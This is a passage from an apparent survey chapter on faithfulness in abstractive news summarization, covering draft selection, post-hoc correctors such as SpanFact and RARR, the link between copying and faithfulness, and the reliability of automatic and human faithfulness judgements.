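Here u_i combines the two scores for sentence i, R_ij measures how much sentences i and j repeat each other, and α sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose three sentences have combined scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6, and α is 0.5. If the first two are nearly identical in meaning (R = 0.8), the pair is worth 1.35. The first and third overlap little (R = 0.1) and are worth 1.45, so the program picks them. It arranges the chosen sentences in the order of their matching source passages and does not rewrite them.

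The main version of the system replaces this sum with a related formula that also rewards variety. The table gives its results on CNN/DailyMail and on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. MiniCheck is the claim-checking program mentioned earlier.

| Dataset and model | MiniCheck: direct | MiniCheck: selected | ROUGE-1: direct | ROUGE-1: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: BART | 95.0 | 97.7 | 44.1 | 39.2 |
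| CNN/DailyMail: Llama 3 8B | 76.0 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 26.4 |
| Multi-News: PRIMERA | 63.1 | 85.4 | 41.1 | 36.7 |
| Multi-News: Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 83.2 | 38.8 | 32.2 |

Llama's MiniCheck score rose from 47.5 to 73.3 on FaithBench, whose articles are hard to summarize faithfully. Wang and colleagues caution that such gains may partly reflect agreement between the automatic scores used for selection and those used for evaluation.

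The human evaluation covered 100 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Annotators preferred the selected summary in 61 pairs and the direct one in 26. They rated the selected summaries 4.47 out of 5 for consistency with the source and the direct ones 4.03. The largest difference was in conciseness, 4.22 against 3.33, so the overall preference is weak evidence of accuracy. Only one person judged each pair, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

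Direct summaries scored slightly higher for coherence. The program scores each sentence alone, so it can take a sentence about "he" from one draft and put it after a sentence about someone else from another. Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in extractive summaries. The program also can't supply a fact that every draft left out, or avoid an error that every draft contains. For example, all six of BART's drafts about the Manchester cancer centre stated a sum of money that the article did not give.

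### Correcting a few words

If every draft contains errors, a program can correct one of them. Zhu and colleagues, who built the fact-graph summarizer FASum, also built a corrector called FC. They trained it on reference summaries in which they had replaced a name or other entity with another of the same type from the article, and FC learned to restore the original.

FC changed 48.3% of BottomUp's summaries on CNN/DailyMail, but 94.4% of the changed summaries had at most three new tokens, and the summaries averaged 48 tokens. In one summary, BottomUp falsely reported Valerie Braham's death, and FC correctly replaced her name with her husband's. It also correctly changed the location of a memorial day from France to Israel. In the last sentence, it correctly changed Israel's prime minister to France's but left the claim that "the terror plot has not been done". According to the article, the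 French authorities had foiled the plot.

Three people compared the original and corrected versions for 100 articles where FC had made a change. They did the same for UniLM, a stronger, pretrained summarizer:

| Original summarizer | Correction more factual (%) | Correction less factual (%) | No difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BottomUp | 42.3 | 15.0 | 42.7 |
| UniLM | 31.2 | 20.4 | 48.4 |

FC helped more often than it hurt, but the margin was much smaller for UniLM, the better summarizer. UniLM's automatic consistency score fell from 87.2 to 87.0.

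*Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes SpanFact, which treats correction as question answering. It blanks out a name, date or number in the summary and looks for the passage in the source that best fills the gap. One summary described Steve Woolfenden, an adult, as 3 years old, and SpanFact replaced his name with his son Leo's. Another said a whale swam nearly 14,000 miles "from oregon state university", whose scientists had helped to track it. SpanFact changed the starting point to Russia's Sakhalin Island.

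The team tested it on 508 summary sentences that people had already labelled, 62 of them as incorrect. The version that checks one entity at a time corrected 18 of the 62 and introduced errors into 3 of the 446 correct ones, so the number of incorrect sentences fell from 62 to 47.

Such a corrector is worth using only if enough of the summary sentences are wrong. At these rates, SpanFact fixes 29% of the wrong sentences and spoils 0.7% of the right ones. If 12% of sentences are wrong, as they were here, it clearly helps. If only 2% are wrong, it would fix about six sentences in a thousand and spoil about seven. It breaks even when roughly 2.3% are wrong. Both rates would change with a different summarizer, but the results for FC with BottomUp and UniLM fit the same pattern.

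SpanFact also has trouble with added details, because it can replace an entity but not delete one. If it finds no suitable passage in the source, it puts the original word back. It learned to do this in training whenever a reference summary contained an entity missing from the article, which is common in XSum. It would therefore probably leave an unsupported "2016" in place. A corrector that rewrites the whole summary could in principle fix more kinds of error, but according to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), an early corrector of this type did no better than SpanFact in human evaluation.

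### Asking a language model to check and revise

Language models can rewrite any part of a summary without special training. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tests two existing procedures, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) and RARR. In both, a model writes questions about the summary, answers them from a body of evidence, and revises the summary to fit the answers. RARR's prompt includes six worked examples, while CoVe's has none.

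The experiment used GPT-4o mini on 819 news summaries from a dataset in which other researchers had altered names and relations. The evidence came from the model's own knowledge, a search engine, or the article itself. In the table, contradiction is a classifier's average estimate of the probability that the revised summary contradicts the human-written one. Factuality is a language model's rating out of 100.

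| Evidence | RARR: contradiction (%) | RARR: factuality | CoVe: contradiction (%) | CoVe: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 40 | 62 | 42 | 45 |
| Google excerpts | 32 | 56 | 34 | 50 |
| Bing excerpts | 35 | 60 | 35 | 46 |
| Source article | 19 | 67 | 18 | 63 |

Using the article as evidence worked best, cutting the contradiction score by about half compared with using the model's own knowledge. Web searches helped less, and they can bring in true information that the article does not contain, which makes a summary less faithful. The results do not include scores for the uncorrected summaries, so they don't show how much either procedure improved them.

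CoVe often rewrote far more than necessary. In a summary about the James Webb Space Telescope, someone had changed "astronomers" to "biologists". With Google excerpts, CoVe detected the error but replaced the news with an explanation that the telescope is not designed for biological observations. In another summary, it said that the chief executive of Ozy Media had been arrested on fraud charges, then added that there was no information about the arrest. RARR corrected the planted errors in this second summary and stayed close to its original wording. In a small test of ten examples with Bing excerpts, 25 people gave RARR's versions an average quality score of 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for CoVe's.

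Other systems check and edit a summary repeatedly. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) has a language model rate a summary's faithfulness on a five-point scale and edit it if it scores below the maximum. This repeats until the summary gets the top score, or for at most five rounds. However, if the same model writes, rates and edits the summary, it may accept its own mistake each time. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (August 2026) identifies this weakness in self-correction generally.

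Seethakantha and colleagues use a separate detector to mark unsupported passages in hospital summaries, such as "leg ultrasound negative" when the notes record no such result. The model revises only those passages, and the detector checks the new version. This repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the system reaches a set number of rounds. Clinicians found fewer hallucinations in summaries from a model trained on these revisions, so the result does not show the effect of revision alone.

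The easiest way to pass any of these checks is to delete the doubtful sentence, even if it contains the main point. *ReFeed* (2025) tries to prevent this by giving the model feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together, and training it to reason about all three before it revises the summary.

### Citations as a check

A summarizer can also cite a passage of the source for each claim. A reader can then check the claim against one or two sentences instead of the whole document, and a program can test each claim against its citation and remove those that fail.

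Asking for citations may also make the generated text somewhat more accurate. In Long and colleagues' comparison of prompts, answers had somewhat higher support scores when the model was asked for citations than when it was only told to attribute its answers to the source. But these scores measure how well the source as a whole supports an answer, so they do not show how often a citation led to the right passage.

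A citation to the right passage does not guarantee that the passage supports the claim. Falke and colleagues quote a sentence generated by the pointer-generator in which "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". In the source sentence, the duchess is due to give birth, so the prince could soon be an older brother. A reader who followed a citation to that exact sentence would see the error at once, but a program that checked only for shared words would miss it, because every word of the claim appears in the passage.

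## Are the gains in faithfulness only a return to copying?

Some of the gains may come only from more copying. Summaries that reuse more of the source's words are usually more faithful, so a method can improve its faithfulness score just by rewording less. In tests that control for copying, selecting carefully among drafts and cleaning the reference summaries still improved faithfulness. Loss truncation, which drops the references a model predicts worst, did no better than training on references that stay close to the source. These tests depend on judgements of faithfulness, and heavily reworded summaries are the hardest for both people and programs to judge.

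### Comparing systems that copy equally

Suppose two systems are each faithful in 86% of their summaries, but system A takes 90% of its words from the source and system B takes 60%. If ordinary summarizers that copy as much as A are faithful 90% of the time, A is four points worse than they are. If those that copy as little as B are faithful 78% of the time, B is eight points better. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, call a system's difference from ordinary summarizers that copy the same amount "effective faithfulness".

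To measure it, they needed to know how faithful ordinary summarizers are at different levels of copying. They used two datasets, Gigaword (news headlines) and WikiHow (how-to articles). They split the training examples into four groups by coverage, the percentage of the reference summary's words that occur in the source. They then trained a separate BART model on each group, without any method for improving faithfulness. Three annotators judged each summary for 200 articles.

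On Gigaword, the four control models took 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words from the source, and their faithfulness scores were 72%, 80%, 87% and 89%. Faithfulness rises steeply with coverage, the share of words taken from the source, and then almost levels off. A method has to score above this curve to show that it does more than copy. The control scores in the table come from straight lines between the four points.

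| System | Words from the source (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Control at the same coverage (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Masking unsupported words | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Selector, stricter setting | 79.9 | 88.0 | 87.9 | +0.1 |

Loss truncation and masking made BART more faithful, but they also made it copy more, and neither reached the faithfulness-abstractiveness trade-off curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying.

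The figures can also be read more favorably to loss truncation. The curve rises by only 0.6 points between ordinary BART's coverage and loss truncation's, while loss truncation gained 3.8, so extra copying explains little of the gain. The control models are a demanding comparison because they were also trained on filtered data, and choosing references that share many words with the source probably removes many that contain unsupported content. Loss truncation helped, but a simple filter based on shared words helped about as much. With only 200 articles, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

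The selector takes one draft from each of the four control models. A version of the FactCC classifier, retrained on human labels, decides which drafts are faithful, and the selector picks the most reworded of those. Its summaries were about as faithful as ordinary BART's, but the share of their words taken from the source was 12 percentage points lower. If people had judged the drafts instead of the classifier, the summaries would have been 98% faithful at a coverage of 64%, so a better classifier could improve the selector's results considerably. On WikiHow, the selector was again above the curve, as was masking, but loss truncation was below it.

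*FactPEGASUS* describes another system that lies above the Gigaword curve. Its pretraining uses sentences chosen partly because they agree with the rest of the document. Before fine-tuning, a program replaces or deletes any names in the reference summaries that the article does not support. This cleaning seems to matter most. On XSum, it reduced the share of summaries that an automatic classifier marked as wrong from 59% to 39%, while contrastive training alone reduced it only to 58%. Human judges called 40% of the full system's XSum summaries factual, compared with 25% of BART's, and found the two sets about equally informative.

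Methods for newer language models are rarely compared with a system that copies equally. Iyer and Caragea report that with BLooP, their bonus for word pairs from the source, Llama's summaries contained only half as many of the new words that the human references use. They consider this loss acceptable for greater faithfulness, but they did not compare BLooP with another system that copies as much.

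### Making one model copy more or less

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, changed how much a trained model copies while it was writing. For every passage of n words that a summary copies, they multiplied the summary's probability by:

2^(−n² / h²)

When h is 4, a copied passage of four words halves the probability, and one of eight words cuts it to a sixteenth. Two separate passages of four words cut it only to a quarter, so the method mainly penalizes long extracts. Dividing the probability by the same factor rewards copying.

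Their abstractiveness score combines five measures of overlap with the source, covering single words, longer sequences, and words that appear in the same order with gaps between them. It runs from 0% for pure copying to 100% for completely new wording. In one example, they generated three summaries of an article about a panda cub that made its debut in a live stream. The first two, which scored 46% and 67%, were correct. The third, which scored 80%, wrongly said that the cub's birth was live-streamed.

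For each setting, annotators checked one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 BART summaries. The last column is an adjusted score, (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness) / 3, which gives faithfulness twice the weight of abstractiveness.

| Training data and setting | Abstractiveness (%) | Faithful (%) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8 | 66.5 |
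| CNN/DailyMail: ordinary | 17.6 | 91.2 | 66.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail: moderate penalty | 43.5 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail: strong penalty | 70.8 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| XSum: copying strongly rewarded | 55.8 | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| XSum: ordinary | 80.8 | 45.3 | 57.2 |
| XSum: strong penalty | 88.3 | 40.7 | 56.5 |

More rewording made both models less faithful, but most of the gap between them remains when they reword equally. Dreyer and colleagues drew a trend line for each model and compared the two at an abstractiveness of 50%. The CNN/DailyMail model was faithful 84% of the time and the XSum model 57%, though the XSum figure lies slightly outside the range they tested. One would expect this remaining gap if training on XSum's references leads a model to hallucinate.

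Some rewording also does little harm to a summary. With the moderate penalty, the CNN/DailyMail model's abstractiveness rose by 26 points and its faithfulness fell by four. ROUGE hardly changed, and human judges comparing informativeness and coherence preferred the reworded summaries. On XSum, where the model already reworded heavily, they preferred the ordinary ones.

The adjusted score changes the ranking of older systems. On CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator was the most faithful of five, at 92.5%, but its abstractiveness was only 5.5%. BART was 91.2% faithful and reworded about three times as much, so its adjusted score is higher, 66.4 to 63.5. It would stay higher unless faithfulness counted almost nine times as much as abstractiveness. BottomUp had nearly the same abstractiveness as BART, about 17%, but was only 67.3% faithful. A difference in copying cannot explain the 24-point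 gap between them. BART's pretraining is a likely cause, although the systems differ in other ways too.

However, the adjusted score is a questionable way to choose a system. In the table above, it favors the CNN/DailyMail model with the strong penalty, which had 23% of its checked sentences unfaithful, over the ordinary model, which had 9%. Few readers would choose the less faithful model. Comparing systems at the same level of copying avoids having to decide how many errors to accept in exchange for new wording.

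### How far can the scores be trusted?

Automatic measures correlate only loosely with human judgements. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores did best, well ahead of ROUGE, but a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The study's question-answering check reached only 0.04. A false summary could pass if the questions didn't cover the false details. One question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer "coal" matched the article even though annotators had marked hallucinations in the summary.

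Some measures of faithfulness mainly detect copying. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 systems. Scores from Goyal and Durrett's relation-checking classifier correlated at 0.76 with the length of the copied passages, but only 0.38 with human judgements. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.59 with copied length and 0.36 with human judgements.

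They also used the scores to decide which of two systems was more faithful. The relation checker was right for 80% of pairs, and choosing the system with longer copied passages was right for 81%. Among systems that were faithful without copying long passages, these figures fell to 38% and 40%, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained to ignore copying reached 59% on this group and 85% overall. Some of the improvements in earlier sections were measured only with FactCC or the relation checker, so they may partly reflect more copying.

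Newer detectors have weaknesses too. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad, 2024) reports that adding harmless sentences with no content to a summary can raise its score on most measures. A prompted language model was the most robust measure tested.

Bao and colleagues chose the summaries in FaithBench because five popular detectors disagreed about them. The best detector on this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, not far above guessing, and GPT-4o had 56%. These results are weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because when detectors disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But the versions of MiniCheck, which weren't used to choose the summaries, did no better than 55%. Detectors can therefore be almost useless on the summaries where a second opinion would help most. FaithJudge does much better, but it needs human labels for the same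 article.

### Human judgements are uncertain too

People also find reworded summaries harder to judge. In a 2020 study by Durmus and colleagues, about 76% to 95% of annotators agreed with the majority about the faithfulness of a typical CNN/DailyMail sentence, depending on the model, compared with 70% to 72% for XSum. If five people judged each sentence, as in the first stage of that study, coin tosses would produce about 69% agreement.

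Experts agree more after they discuss their answers. Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators specialize in detecting hallucinations, but when they worked alone in the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly wrong, and 0.58 with the borderline categories included.

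Another problem is that most test collections have only one label for each summary. By the usual definition, a single false sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators instead accept a summary if most of it is right. To test this, they had five language models judge every sentence and combined the verdicts in two ways. The strict rule takes the lowest verdict, so a three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores 0. The lenient rule takes the average, which gives that summary 0.67.

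On two of the four collections, the average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models. On HaluEval, the largest model's correlation with the labels was 0.47 using the average and 0.39 using the strict rule. On the other two collections, the average did better for only three of the five models. The strict rule is more sensitive to a model's own mistakes, so the team checked a sample of sentences by hand and calculated that the models were accurate enough for the comparison.

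They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models rejected the same sentence or sentences. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. A manual review of 78 rejected sentences confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A detector that agrees closely with human labels may therefore have learned to overlook an occasional unfaithful sentence.

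This bias matters less for the two studies that controlled for copying, because Gigaword and WikiHow summaries are usually a single sentence, and Dreyer and colleagues asked about one sentence at a time. Some bias remains, since Zhang, Feng and Zhou found the same pattern when they split sentences into smaller claims.

### More new wording does not mean more errors

The amount of rewording is easier to measure than faithfulness, but one cannot stand in for the other. In July 2026, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, proposed a ratio that compares the new wording in a summary with that in its reference:

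ratio = (share of new word pairs in the summary)³ / (share of new word pairs in the reference)³

If 20% of a summary's word pairs are new and 10% of the reference's are, the ratio is 8. Under the paper's rule, any ratio above 2 counts as a high risk of hallucination. By this measure, 22 of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from a PEGASUS model trained on XSum were high-risk, but nobody checked whether those summaries contained errors.

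The false statement that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898" shows why such a check is necessary. Only one in nine of its word pairs is new, compared with 54% in typical CNN/DailyMail references, so its ratio is about 0.009, far below the warning level. The ratio helps describe how much a system rewords, but a correct paraphrase would trigger the warning before this sentence did.

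### When is copying the better choice?

For many purposes, a summary should stay close to the source. A lawyer looking through case documents or a doctor reading a patient's history may need the exact wording and a quick way to check it. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, recommend quotation for such work, based on human ratings of answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from plain extracts to free rewriting. People took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence against its citation than a quoted one, and up to three times as long with the most freely written answers.

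In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), extracted summaries had the highest average faithfulness, as measured by MiniCheck. Extracting passages first and then rewriting them was nearly as faithful and came closer to the reference answers. An extract can still mislead when its context is missing, but a reader can easily find the original passage.

Rewording can help because quotation often leaves the reader with too much work. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, quoted answers averaged 57 words and paraphrased ones 60, while answers that could also drop details and draw conclusions averaged 33. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer listed facts about both films and both directors, while the condensed one began with "No". A quoted answer meant to explain to a third-grader how the Episcopal Church is organized included the words "bicameral"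 and "synodical". People rated the condensed answers up to three times as useful as the quoted ones.

Newer language models have not removed this tension. In *Not too long do read* (2025), researchers who wrote very short summaries of scientific papers used more new wording than any of the language models tested. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.69 between summaries' similarity to their references and their automatic faithfulness scores. GPT-5 scored best on faithfulness in that comparison. But the references may contain unsupported details, so a summary that resembles them less is not necessarily worse.

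The hardest cases need both plain wording and accuracy, such as explaining medical records to patients. Worledge and colleagues found no system that was both highly useful and easy to verify. Their most promising approach was to choose the supporting quotations first and write a condensed answer from them. At least 95% of the citations in those answers supported something in the sentence they accompanied. When GPT-4 wrote the answer first and a program looked for citations afterwards, the citations fully supported only 43% of the sentences. Even when the quotations are chosen first, the researchers would have an expert check the text before a patient relies on it.
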